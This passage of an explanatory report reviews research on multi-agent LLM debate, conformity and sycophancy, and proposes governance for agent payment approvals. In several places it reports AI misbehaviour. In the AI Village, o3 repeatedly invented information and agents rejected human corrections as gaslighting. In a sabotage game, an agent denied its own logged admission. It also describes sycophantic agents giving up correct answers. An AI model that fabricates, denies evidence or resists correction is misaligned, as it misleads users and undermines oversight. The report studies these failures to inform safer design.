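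A more selective rule restored the original answer only if the majority changed in round 1. On a different set of 1,255 debates, it prevented 74 collapses and lost 56 corrections. All 74 prevented collapses were in four groups of debates especially prone to collapse. In the rest, the rule prevented no collapses and lost seven corrections. Similarly, when Hao and colleagues prompted for independent thinking from the agents most likely to change their answers, the prompt reduced both harmful and helpful changes, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

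Models that reason at length before answering still showed both effects. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used more reasoning effort, its collapses fell from 43 to 33 over 2,000 questions, and its corrections from 78 to 49.

### Agreeable debaters and agreeable judges

Sycophancy usually means that a model flatters its user or agrees too readily. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) extends the term to agents that put harmony with other agents ahead of their assigned job. A sycophantic debater gives up a correct answer to match its peers. A sycophantic judge, which chooses between the debaters' answers, endorses a confident or polished one without evaluating it.

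They ran debates with Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B, on general exam questions and on everyday common-sense questions. Their main measure applies to debates that begin in disagreement with at least one agent right:

disagreement collapse rate = such debates that do not end in unanimous agreement on the right answer ÷ all such debates

The rate was 62.7% for two copies of Qwen on the exam questions. This includes debates that ended in disagreement, so it is not the share of correct answers that debate destroyed. The rate fell to 45.8% when a judge chose the final answer, and was 31.7% with three copies and no judge.

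Yao and colleagues then had GPT-5-mini read the common-sense debates and score each agent's sycophancy. Debaters with higher scores abandoned correct answers more often (a correlation of 0.90), and judges with higher scores chose wrong answers more often (0.64). The debater correlation is less impressive than it looks, because GPT-5-mini was instructed to look for agents that had changed their responses to match others, which partly overlaps with abandoning correct answers.

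Changing the agents' instructions gives better evidence of cause. Yao and colleagues wrote eight prompts, ranging from a "troublemaker" that puts accuracy first to a "peacemaker" that tries to please the others. On the common-sense questions, accuracy for two Qwen agents ranged from 82.0% with two peacemakers to 83.9% with the best combination. For a Qwen agent debating a Llama agent, it ranged from 79.0% with the worst combination to 82.1% with two troublemakers. The largest gap between the best and worst combinations in any setting was 5.9 points, on the exam questions.

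They recommend mixing peacemakers with troublemakers. This mix worked best in debates between three agents, but the Qwen and Llama pair did best with no peacemaker. Sycophancy also increased in later rounds, so they advise stopping after two or three.

The judge's prompt made little difference, and accuracy on the common-sense questions stayed around 86–87%. This may be because an instruction to please the other agents gives a judge little guidance when those agents disagree with one another.

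### Whether an agent that gives in has changed its mind

Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked inside language models for something comparable to the private disagreement a person may still feel after giving way in a meeting. They used two-step questions. To name the country where Albert Einstein was born, for example, a model would first identify the city, Ulm, and then the country, Germany. The intermediate fact, which they call the bridge, normally appeared nowhere in the conversation.

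The model first answered correctly on its own, then answered again after three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer. Ni and Zou examined its internal activity at the second answer with a Jacobian lens, which translates activity partway through a model into the words the model is disposed to produce. They measured how often the bridge was among the top 100 entries in the model's vocabulary of at least 128,000, then subtracted the rate for an unrelated bridge. A score of zero therefore means no sign of the original bridge.

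They also repeated the test with the model's first answer hidden from it. The scores in this table are for agents that gave in.

| Model | Gave in, own answer visible | Gave in, own answer hidden | Bridge score, visible | Bridge score, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

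When their own first answer was hidden, agents of all four models still represented the bridge while giving the peers' answer. They could not have worked backwards from their first answer, so they must have derived the bridge from the question again. Hiding that answer also made Qwen3.5-4B far more likely to adopt the peers' answer, so the design of a debate can change how reliable its agents' agreement is.

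A high score shows that the model is still computing a step towards the right answer, but not that it believes that answer. A model might work out the city whenever it reads the question, whatever it says afterwards, much as a person can follow an argument without accepting it.

A low score is even harder to interpret. When a coordinator ordered the agents to report something else regardless of what they believed, the score fell to 0.25 for Qwen3.5-4B and almost to zero for the other models. Nothing had persuaded these agents, so a low score cannot show that an agent has changed its mind.

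Ni and Zou also found that the bridge could still affect the answer in the two Qwen models. They took agents that had given in and pushed their internal activity towards the original bridge. At the most effective strength, this made the original answer the most likely one in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% when they pushed towards an unrelated bridge. It had almost no effect on Gemma or Llama.

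A company would not get better results by counting these hidden answers instead of the stated ones. In the first round of free debates, the majority stated answer was right at least as often as the majority hidden answer. For Qwen3.5-4B, for example, the stated majority was right 76% of the time and the hidden majority 71%.

### How a small bias becomes the group's answer

Discussion can also produce a lopsided result when no agent starts with a strong view. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, explains this with a model that physicists developed for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with its neighbours. For a choice between two options, a simplified version is

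next average = tanh((c × average + b) ÷ T)

The average runs from −1, when every agent chooses one option, to +1, when every agent chooses the other. The bias b is an agent's own slight preference, and c is the pull of conformity, which grows with the number of other agents it can see. T is noise. Developers control it through the sampling temperature, which sets how randomly a model chooses words. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and +1.

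While the average is small, each round multiplies it by roughly c ÷ T and adds a little bias. If c ÷ T is above 1, the group's lean keeps growing until nearly everyone agrees. If it is below 1, the lean stays small. The table works this through for a bias of 0.05, showing the share of agents that choose the favoured option. (These numbers are illustrative.)

| Round | Conformity, low noise (c = 1, T = 0.5) | Conformity, high noise (c = 1, T = 2) | No conformity, low noise (c = 0, T = 0.5) |
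|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 51% | 55% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% | 55% |
| 3 | 80% | 52% | 55% |
| 4 | 93% | 52% | 55% |
| 5 | 97% | 52% | 55% |

The bias is the same in every column, but it produces near-unanimity only when agents conform and noise is low. In a real debate with a handful of agents, chance makes the threshold less sharp and can lead the group to either answer.

Okawa saw this pattern in practical tasks. When ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents running at a low temperature discussed which shares to buy, they settled within a round or two on portfolios heavy in American companies. These portfolios earned less than those the agents chose at higher temperatures. A company that sets a low temperature to get consistent decisions could likewise turn its reviewers' slight tendency to call invoices new into a unanimous vote.

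In most of the controlled tests, agents chose between two symbols or assigned jobs to a man or a woman. These tasks had no right answer, so the results concern shared bias more than shared error. Conformity also doesn't explain every case. Okawa estimated conformity from the debates about jobs and found that it was negative for the GPT models, meaning that they tended to move away from the group. If that is right, any biased consensus among them on this task must come mainly from their individual preferences.

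Mixing models weakened the effect. Groups of three identical agents, running GPT-4.1, Llama 405B or DeepSeek V3, ended with averages between −0.7 and 0.5 as Okawa varied the bias. In mixed groups, the range narrowed to −0.5 to 0.2. Models differ in how strongly they respond to the same majority, so a mixed group reacts less sharply as a whole and may stop at partial agreement. Giving the agents different temperatures also reduced bias in the investment task.

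### The contact list that never existed

The AI Village's imaginary contact list shows how a false belief can take hold without a debate or a vote. In May and June 2025, four agents (OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4) were organising an event in San Francisco to celebrate a story they had written. AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event* explains that when o3 asked for the imaginary list to be looked up, Sonnet took the request as an instruction to create one and made an empty file.

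The search continued for four days despite repeated corrections from people. During that time, Opus tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox, but the result contained only the agents themselves and the project's helpdesk. Reid and colleagues estimate that the search took more than eight hours of every agent's time. The event did take place, and 23 people came.

This was false consensus, because four agents agreed on something untrue and reinforced one another. Reid and colleagues also classify it as shared-understanding drift, in which the files, terms and conventions that a group relies on gradually stop matching the facts. Each agent may reason sensibly, but from wrong information. A new debate can start from fresh answers, but the Village's agents started each session with the same file and with memories that mentioned the list.

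Those memories were unlikely to preserve any doubt. Kozobarich, an outside observer, describes how they work in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. After 40 actions an agent decides what to add to its memory, and when the memory grows too long, the agent summarises it. This process tends to keep conclusions but lose the uncertainty behind them. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* quotes an organiser who told the agents that their belief in lost sign-up responses was false too. The organiser thought one agent had probably hallucinated the responses and all of them had then recorded the claim in memory.

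Correcting such a belief is difficult because the agents can weigh the correction against their own records. Kozobarich describes agents that spent a day searching for a document that did not exist and then interpreted a human correction as gaslighting. They took the logs of their search as evidence that the document existed. Reid and colleagues point out that current conformity tests measure how easily an agent adopts a wrong answer, not how strongly it resists correction afterwards.

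A confident denial can also make agents doubt an accurate record. In a game where some agents were secret saboteurs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally admitted in the group chat that it was one, then denied saying so. Another agent produced the timestamped logs, but several agents still began to doubt the evidence, and the agent that had first noticed the admission apologised for spreading unverified information.

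The four agents looking for the contact list were models from three companies, but this didn't protect them from the error. Once o3 had invented the list, the others encountered it in the chat, in the shared file and later in their own memories, so different models were all relying on the same false evidence. Okawa's mixed groups faced an easier problem, since their agents saw one another's choices but no fabricated file that seemed to settle the question.

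The Village eventually banned o3 after it had repeatedly spread invented information for months. The ban stopped o3 from adding new claims, but could not by itself remove the old ones from the other agents' memories.

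## Designing checks and votes for agent teams

Debate corrects some wrong answers but also overturns some right ones, so a company has to decide whether its reviewer agents should discuss an invoice. It could instead count their separate answers as votes, or have each agent reconsider alone before voting.

### Voting compared with debate

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compares a majority vote on agents' first answers with several forms of debate lasting two, three or five rounds. Teams of five agents, all running the same small model, answered seven sets of questions on subjects including arithmetic, medicine and common sense. The table shows average accuracy across the seven sets.

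| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Best form of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |

For Qwen, arithmetic accounts for the whole difference between voting and debate. Voting got 99% of the arithmetic questions right and debate got 76%, while both methods scored about 73% on the other six sets. For Llama, voting still beat debate without the arithmetic questions.

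Choi and colleagues explain the result with a simple model of belief. Each agent starts with some imaginary votes for each answer, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the votes. In each round it adds one vote for every answer it reads. Suppose every agent starts with three votes for the right answer and two for a wrong one, a belief of 60%. If an agent then reads five answers, on average three will be right, which brings it to six votes out of ten, still 60%. If four are right, its belief rises to 70%, and if two are right it falls to 50%, but these changes cancel out on average, which makes the belief what mathematicians call a martingale.

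The model counts only the agents' answers, so their arguments have no effect on the debate it describes. It can't show that debate is useless when one agent can produce a payment record. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the model with another theory, in which debate can provably beat a majority vote under different assumptions.

Somewhat newer models gained a little from debate. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, three debating agents were about one percentage point more accurate than a vote on their first answers with Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-E4B, with no clear gain for Llama-3.1-8B. But debate also raised the share of questions on which all three agents agreed on a wrong answer, by 3.1 to 7.4 points compared with agents reconsidering alone for the same number of rounds. On questions where they initially disagreed, three debating agents were worth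 only 1.02 to 1.07 independent votes after twelve rounds, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents working alone. A company that treats unanimity as a sign of safety could lose more from the added unanimous errors than it gains from the extra point of accuracy.

### What debate costs

*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested larger teams on harder questions. Ten copies of one model answered each question, revised their answers twice and then voted. In the debate condition, each agent read the other nine agents' answers and a shortened version of their reasoning. In a second condition the agents revised alone, and in a third they read reasoning about unrelated problems. The questions came from GSM-Hard, a set of mathematics problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard, which covers subjects such as college physics and formal logic.

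| Questions and model | Debate | Revising alone | Unrelated reasoning | Text processed in debate, relative to revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% | 3.4 times |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% | 2.2 times |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% | 3.3 times |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% | 2.8 times |
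| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 2.2 times |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% | 2.7 times |

Revising alone beat debate in every row, although the differences for Llama could be due to chance. Debate used more tokens, mostly for reading. On GSM-Hard, Qwen wrote about the same amount in both conditions but read five times as much in debate.

Bertalanič and Fortuna describe three ways in which debate failed. In conformity, agents adopt the most common answer from the previous round. They did this up to 85.5% of the time, including cases where that answer was right. In contextual fragility, the additional text disrupts correct reasoning, and Ministral abandoned 70% of its right answers on GSM-Hard. In consensus collapse, at least one agent has the right answer but a different answer wins the vote, which lowered Ministral's accuracy on GSM-Hard by 32.3 percentage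 points.

The figures for Ministral on GSM-Hard may exaggerate the problem because agents had a strict length limit on those questions. When the researchers tried the same limit on MMLU-Hard, 82% of Ministral's answers were unusable, many because the model reached the limit. They raised the limit for MMLU-Hard but not for GSM-Hard.

The benefit of reconsidering alone is also uncertain. The first prompt limited reasoning to four lines, so the later rounds may have helped mainly by giving agents more space to reason. A single agent with ten times the usual space did about as well as a full debate. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, reconsidering alone made Llama less accurate.

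### When agents hold different facts

In all these experiments, every agent had the same question and information, so its peers had no new facts to offer. In the invoice example, each agent sees something different. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes a similar case in which one agent knows which type of connector a customer ordered and another knows which type arrived. If there are two equally common types, each agent can only estimate a 50% chance of a match. Combining the estimates still gives 50%, but if the agents tell each other the types, they can determine whether the delivery matches the order.

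Chu and Shen tested 60 pairs of orders and products. The best way of combining the agents' estimates got 44 right when agents passed on only those, but when they passed on the facts, a model reading them got all 60 right.

The same can happen with a resent invoice. Suppose the intake agent knows the invoice is for delivery 812, and the ledger agent knows the company has already paid for it. Neither fact is suspicious alone, so both agents may vote to pay. The intake agent should send the delivery number and let the ledger agent look it up. In Chu and Shen's tests with a tight limit on message length, when an agent received the query first, it found the right table entry in all 100 cases, compared with 74 when it had to send entries without knowing which one mattered. The advantage disappeared when the whole table could fit in the message.

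Agents also have to be willing to reveal what they know. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, model a team in which an agent that disagrees with the majority either states its own answer or hides its disagreement. A correct minority can win over the team only if

c < γ ÷ (γ + a)

Here c is how often agents hide their disagreement, and a is how often an agent that hides its disagreement also privately adopts the majority's answer. γ is the net rate at which seeing disagreement moves agents to the right answer. If a is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, the threshold for c is about 0.55, so the team can recover from a wrong majority if agents hide less than about 55% of their disagreements.

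In tests of nine models, each agent held some of the clues to a task. Discussion gave large gains over voting on HiddenBench, where each private clue ruled out one option, but small gains on medical diagnosis and multi-step questions. Telling agents to answer honestly increased the gain from discussion, and stressing team cohesion reduced it. Switching off the models' step-by-step reasoning also increased the gain. With reasoning on, agents adopted the majority's answer more readily and tended to share only the clues that supported their own answer.

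Teams almost never succeeded unless they shared enough clues to determine the answer. Their accuracy was therefore roughly the share of rounds in which they did so, multiplied by how often they then used the clues correctly. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), which introduced HiddenBench, likewise found that discussion helped but didn't reliably bring out facts that only one agent had. For an invoice, software can avoid much of this problem by attaching the delivery record to the request, so that no agent has to decide whether to mention it.

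### Judging when no record can settle the question

Sometimes a team has to judge something it can't look up, such as what caused a multi-agent system to fail. Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026) studied this judgement in *POIROT*. In their largest test, they sabotaged one of twelve agents running a simulated trading firm. Each agent then voted privately on which of 15 components was at fault, and could name more than one. The table shows how often the combined vote was right, depending on what the agents had seen before voting.

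| What agents had seen | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The session log | 83% | 67% | 37% |
| The log and their own written self-assessment | 85% | 83% | 67% |
| Everyone's self-assessments | 36% | 34% | 54% |
| Everyone's self-assessments, after questioning one another | 67% | 48% | 50% |
| (One judge in place of a team) | 54% | 33% | 40% |

Writing a self-assessment helped two of the three models a great deal, but reading other agents' assessments hurt all three. The sessions contained a harmless oddity, a data feed with financial results dated later than the simulated day, which many agents mentioned in their assessments. After reading these, agents usually kept their own suspect but added the analyst who used the feed. The analyst then received as many votes as the real culprit, so the total was wrong. With GPT-OSS 120B, 82% of votes kept the culprit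 and added an innocent component.

In 121 shorter cases from another benchmark, reading the assessments made agents unanimous more often but had no clear effect on accuracy. People can react similarly. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), discussion raised human judges' average confidence from 66% to 71%, while their accuracy stayed at about 62–63%.

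Private voting after a self-assessment beat the single judge in all nine combinations of model and test, although one of the differences could be due to chance. This comparison may overstate POIROT's advantage, because its software named exactly as many components as there were faults, while the judge had to decide how many to name. The comparison between versions of POIROT doesn't have this problem. In the trading and medical tests, private voting processed 5 to 23 times as much text as the single judge, and the version with questioning processed up to 111 times as much.

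If a company discovers that it has paid a supplier twice, it should collect a private account of what happened from each agent before any agent reads another's.

### Speaking order, shorter discussions and assigned dissent

Varying the order in which agents speak might stop the first speaker from setting the answer, but there is little evidence either way. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that agents leaned towards the peer at the top of the list, but that peer was also always the most confident, so either its position or its confidence could explain the effect. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, moving an agent's own earlier answer within the prompt made almost no difference, but labelling a peer's answer as the agent's own drew the agent strongly towards it.

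Showing agents fewer peers did little to reduce conformity. On GSM-Hard, Qwen agents that saw two peers adopted the most common answer 69% of the time, compared with 73% for those that saw all nine, and they were never more accurate than agents working alone. Reducing the number of rounds helped more. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, Qwen's average accuracy in the most open form of debate fell from 73.8% with two rounds to 70.5% with five. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) also found little benefit from additional rounds, though going from two agents to six raised accuracy on one set of mathematics problems from 53.4% to 56.6%. These tests changed the number of peers or rounds, so they don't show the effect of keeping a shorter record of the discussion.

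A company could also assign one agent to argue against the majority. Bertalanič and Fortuna warn that forced objections might drive out correct answers, but they call this speculation and didn't test it. Yao and colleagues' "troublemaker" prompts come closest to a test, and their effects were small and depended on the team. An agent's objections give no information if it objects to every invoice. It would be more useful to have the agent search for an earlier payment for the same delivery and report what it finds. Instructing agents to answer honestly is a milder alternative, because it brings out only the disagreement they already have.

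### When agreement releases money

In most of these experiments, a wrong group answer only lowered a test score. If agreement releases a payment, an attacker has a reason to corrupt the voters. When any three of five reviewers can approve a payment, an attacker who controls three can steal the money. If all five must approve, the attacker has to control all five to steal but can block every payment by controlling one.

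For decades, computer scientists have studied voting in groups where some participants are corrupt, under the name Byzantine agreement. A Byzantine fault can take any form, so a faulty participant may stay silent, lie, or tell different participants different things. In 1980, Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved that a group needs at least 3f + 1 participants to tolerate f faulty ones.

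Suppose the company keeps its payment records on three servers, one of which may be faulty, and two requests arrive to pay invoice 4417 into different bank accounts, A and B. The servers must not approve both. The company can't require all three servers to approve a payment, because a faulty server might never reply, so two approvals have to be enough. But if one working server approves A and the other approves B, the faulty server can approve both, giving each payment the two approvals it needs to go through.

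With four servers, the company can require three approvals and still proceed if one server is silent. Each payment then needs at least two honest servers. There are only three honest servers and each approves only one payment, so at most one payment can go through. In general, a group of n can wait for only n − f replies. Any two sets of n − f replies have at least n − 2f participants in common, and at least one of those must be honest:

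n − 2f > f, so n ≥ 3f + 1

This argument applies to networks with unpredictable delays, where the bound holds even if participants sign their messages. The 1980 proof instead assumes that messages arrive on time from known senders, but that participants can't prove to others what they received. If messages arrive on time and carry unforgeable signatures, a smaller group is enough. Every version assumes a fixed group with at most f faulty members.

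Byzantine agreement ensures that honest participants settle on the same value, but not that the value is true. If all the servers start with the same false entry, they will agree on it. A reviewer that misreads an invoice but follows the voting rules still counts as honest, because "honest" here only means following the protocol.

Even if the company counts such mistakes as faults, similar models can fail together and exceed f, the number of faults the group can tolerate. A group of nine can tolerate two faults, but all nine of Kohli's model judges were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 cases.

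The bound also assumes that each participant is a separate party. In a Sybil attack, someone who registered three of the four voters would control any vote that needs three approvals. An agent that can create sub-agents could do the same without malicious intent, by asking three copies of itself for approval. The company should fix the list of voters in advance and count votes by owner, not by agent.

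### Endorsements in PerMIT

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a voting system for memory shared by many agents. An agent can't read outside content, such as the text of a web page, until a user or a checking model has confirmed that exact content. Each confirmation is signed and counts as an endorsement, and each identity can endorse an entry only once. When an entry has N recent endorsements for use with a particular tool, other users' agents can use it with that tool without checking it again. A qualifying rejection stops the entry from gaining this exemption and sends it to a panel. In live tests, N was 10, and the 31-seat panel needed 20 acceptances to clear an entry or 12 rejections to remove it.

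If nobody rejects a malicious entry, the chance that it gains enough endorsements is at most

(1 − q)^(N − f)

where q is the chance that an honest reviewer catches it and f is the number of identities the attacker can obtain. Suppose N is 10, f is 3 and q is 0.5. The attacker supplies three endorsements, so seven honest reviewers would all have to miss the problem, which has a probability of 0.5⁷, or 0.8%. If the attacker can obtain ten identities, the formula gives 100%. The guarantee therefore depends on somebody limiting how many identities one party can hold. There is also a risk that the panel wrongly clears an entry, and raising N doesn't reduce it.

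Shared errors weaken the protection too. If each of the seven honest reviewers missed the problem half the time, the probability that all seven missed it would be 0.8% if their errors were independent, but 50% if they shared a blind spot and always missed it together. Correlated verdicts also raised the risk in simulations by Jiang and colleagues, who recommend drawing reviewers from different models and users. In live tests, none of 12 planted malicious entries gained community approval, but the tests didn't include attackers who kept adapting their text to get past the reviewing models.

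Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that trust in PerMIT concerns provenance and authorisation, "not factual correctness", and that shared memory may still contain inaccurate or invented claims. Honest users could all endorse an account number that doesn't belong to the supplier. An endorsement also isn't tied to a task, so an agent could reuse an endorsed account number to pay a different invoice. A payment therefore needs its own authorisation and fact check.

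### An approval rule for the invoice

Ordinary software, not a model, should release the payment, and only if two conditions hold:

1. The payment agent presents a valid grant from the user that covers this supplier, account, amount and invoice, and nobody has used or revoked the grant.
2. The company's ledger contains an order and a delivery that match the invoice, and no earlier payment for that delivery.

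The software reads the ledger itself instead of relying on an agent's summary. It searches by delivery because a resent invoice may have a new number. The delivery record should come from whoever received the goods, not from the invoice. Before sending money, the software marks both the grant and the delivery as used, in a single step, so two agents can't both pay.

| Request | Grant | Ledger | Result |
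|---|---|---|---|
| $1,800 for an unpaid delivery | Covers it | Matches | Pay |
| $9,000 that the company really owes | Limit is $2,000 | Matches | Ask the user |
| An old $1,800 invoice under a new number | Covers it | Delivery already paid for | Refuse |
| $1,800 to an account number from an email | Doesn't cover that account | Matches | Hold until an employee has phoned the supplier |
| $1,800 while the ledger is offline | Covers it | Unknown | Hold |

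The reviewer agents can delay a payment, but even a unanimous vote can't replace a missing grant or ledger record. They answer privately first, then exchange any records they have found. One objection that cites a record, such as an earlier payment, should be enough to hold the invoice for a person to look at. An objection without evidence should need a second reviewer's support. If five reviewers each wrongly object to 5% of good invoices, independently of one another, 23% of good invoices will get at least one objection, but only 2.3% will get two or more.

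Some legitimate bills won't fit the rule. Rent and subscriptions involve no delivery, so the software would have to match those bills to a contract and a billing period instead.

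## Governance within and between organisations

The approval rule for the invoice works because one company controls everything the rule depends on: the user's grant, the ledger, the payment software and all four agents. If the supplier starts using its own agent to send the bills, the company can't read that agent's instructions, see its logs or switch it off, and may not know that the sender is an agent.

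### Who can act in each setting

In a report that Gradient Institute prepared and Australia's AI Safety Institute published in August 2026, Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the least governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent and can change or stop any of them. Under federated governance, several organisations accept shared rules that they negotiate or that an intermediary, such as a marketplace, sets. In open environments, no authority covers all the agents, so companies can adopt common standards but nobody can make other companies follow them.

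An "organisation" in this scheme can be a single department, so even two departments with their own payment agents may need shared rules. The table shows the invoice example in each of the three settings.

| Control | One company governs every agent | Both companies trade through a marketplace | No common authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforce the user's $2,000 limit | Company's payment software | Company's payment software | Company's payment software |
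| Find out who runs an agent | Company's own register | Marketplace's register | Only if the other side has joined an identity scheme the company trusts |
| Reconstruct what happened | Company's logs | Both companies' logs, if the rules require sharing | Company's own logs, unless the other side cooperates |
| Test all the agents together | Company runs the test | Marketplace can require a joint test | Company tests against stand-ins that it builds itself |
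| Undo a mistaken transfer | Reverse it in the accounts | Waiting period or dispute process | The recipient's goodwill, or a court |

The $2,000 limit holds in every setting because the company's own software enforces it. The ledger check and the phone call to the supplier also still work, but the company can no longer observe the other agent or correct a mistake on its own.

Reid and colleagues illustrate the second loss with a company that authorises a purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000. During several days of negotiation, a manager notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it, but the agent checked its authority only at the start and closes the deal above the new limit. Inside one company, somebody could cancel the order, but here the seller has a deal it can act on, and the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process. The marketplace could reduce this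 risk by making both agents confirm the terms in a fixed format and then holding the deal for a day before it becomes final, although honest sellers would also have to wait the extra day for every order.

A company can also move into a riskier setting without noticing. It may have built its intake agent to read emails from people, and a supplier may then start using an agent without announcing it. Or the supplier's agent on the marketplace may ask the intake agent to move to another messaging service, where the marketplace's identity checks and dispute rules don't apply. Reid and colleagues recommend letting an agent connect only to services on an approved list. The agent should treat any address the other side supplies as information, not as an instruction to connect.

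Where organisations share no common authority, one recommendation is to assume that any counterparty may be hostile. A company can then keep its agent's job very narrow, for example by letting it only extract details from strangers' invoices. The alternative is to join voluntary schemes for identifying agents, but these are immature. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents.

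### Assigning responsibility

After a bad payment, the company needs to know which agent's action caused it and which person is responsible for that agent, and it can establish one without the other.

If five reviewer agents run the same model with the same instructions and one of them opens a ledger, a log entry that reads "reviewer agent" doesn't show which one did. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each running instance a persistent identifier, linked to a named owner who oversees its configuration and behaviour. The link breaks if several people share the agent's account, if an agent serves many users without recording whose task it is doing, or if the company's register never connected agents to owners. A payment agent that serves many users, for example, needs to log the user's name beside each payment.

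South adds that services often can't tell an agent's actions from its user's. If the payment agent logs in with an employee's password, the bank's records will show that the employee made the payment. South would replace this impersonation with explicit delegation, in which the agent identifies itself and proves whom it is acting for. In late 2025, no widely used protocol supported an agent that works for a team whose members have different permissions.

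Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority gives similar advice in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which recommends giving each agent a unique identity that others can verify cryptographically, keeping a central register of agents, and recording whether an agent was acting independently or for a particular user. The framework allows a company to tie the identity to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. A supervising agent can't be held accountable, so the company has to follow the chain until it reaches a person. A department is better, but its name alone doesn't identify whom to call if, for example, payments go wrong at night.

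The log also has to cover the whole delegation chain. For the invoice, it must include the user's grant, the intake agent's summary, the ledger query and its result, each reviewer's answer, the payment request and the bank's reply. AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, requires this kind of logging from companies that adopt it. When the chain crosses into another company, each company can sign the part of the log that covers its own agents. The parts can be matched only if both companies used the same identifiers for the agents and the transaction.

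### Harm that no single agent caused

Even a complete log may not show a decisive mistake. Suppose the supplier's agent reissues any bill that is unpaid after 30 days, and gives it a new number so that the reminder won't look like a duplicate email. The company's ledger agent checks for earlier payments by invoice number, which worked well while suppliers kept the same number for each bill. The company pays the original bill on the thirtieth day, just as the reissued one goes out, and then pays the reissued one too. Either rule would have been harmless with a different trading partner.

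Reid and colleagues use the term "diffuse causation" for harm that results from the interaction of actions that were each reasonable. An investigator can attribute such harm only to the participating agents together, and better logging won't change that. Reid and colleagues propose assigning accountability in advance to roles, such as the owner of a system or the person with authority to approve its use.

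The company could make its head of accounts payable responsible for duplicate payments, whichever agent or rule produced them. That person would need the power to stop the agents and change how the ledger agent searches, because otherwise the company would only have chosen in advance whom to blame. Responsibility for repairing the process is separate from who bears the loss, which a contract could settle by requiring the supplier to return any duplicate payment within ten days, with no need to prove fault.

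A drawback of this arrangement is that a vendor has less reason to improve a faulty agent if the customer's own manager always takes responsibility. The company should still investigate, because log evidence that an agent was faulty may support a claim against its vendor.

### What "authorised" means to each side

Two companies' agents can exchange correctly formatted messages and still misunderstand each other if each follows its own company's definition of a term. For example, a buyer's payment agent might mark an invoice "authorised" once the user has approved it. The supplier's agent might interpret "authorised" to mean that the bank has committed the money, and ship the next order.

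Reid and colleagues give "authorised" and "deadline" as examples of such terms. They also report that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, treats differing definitions as something an attacker could exploit. A hostile agent could look for the word whose meaning most favours it. Reid and colleagues propose a shared vocabulary, backed by a clause that establishes whose interpretation prevails in a dispute.

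A format check can't enforce that vocabulary because it confirms only that the field contains an allowed value. The companies could reduce misreading by replacing the single word with separate fields for who gave permission, for what amount, when the permission expires, and whether the bank has sent the money.

### What a signed record proves

Li and Xia describe a company whose agent renews a cloud service. The provider sees a properly authenticated request, but it can't see the employee's original instruction or the limits on the agent, or tell whether something the agent read along the way changed the task. The company can produce its logs, but it also controls them.

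The same difficulty arises in the other direction in the invoice example. The supplier might sign a record saying that it delivered the goods on Tuesday.

| What the company wants to know | What the signature establishes |
|---|---|
| Did the supplier issue this record? | Yes, provided that nobody else has its key |
| Has anyone altered it since? | No, because an alteration would invalidate the signature |
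| Did the goods arrive? | Nothing |
| Is anything missing, such as a later return? | Nothing |
| Could the supplier's agent agree these terms? | Nothing, unless the record links to a valid grant |
| Does the company have to pay? | Nothing by itself; the contract and the law decide |

Li and Xia call it "evidence laundering" when a well-formed signature makes a false record look reliable. An attacker who controls a supplier's systems can invent a delivery and sign the record of it. A dishonest supplier can also leave out an unfavourable record, or show one signed account to its customer and another to its auditor. To detect this, the customer needs evidence that the supplier doesn't control, such as a receipt from the customer's own warehouse. An independent assessor could also help by stating what it examined and what it assumed.

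The signature is still useful in a dispute. Reid and colleagues write that signing records the signer's commitment to the account's accuracy, though it doesn't prove that the action happened. The supplier can't easily change its story once the warehouse produces a contradictory receipt.

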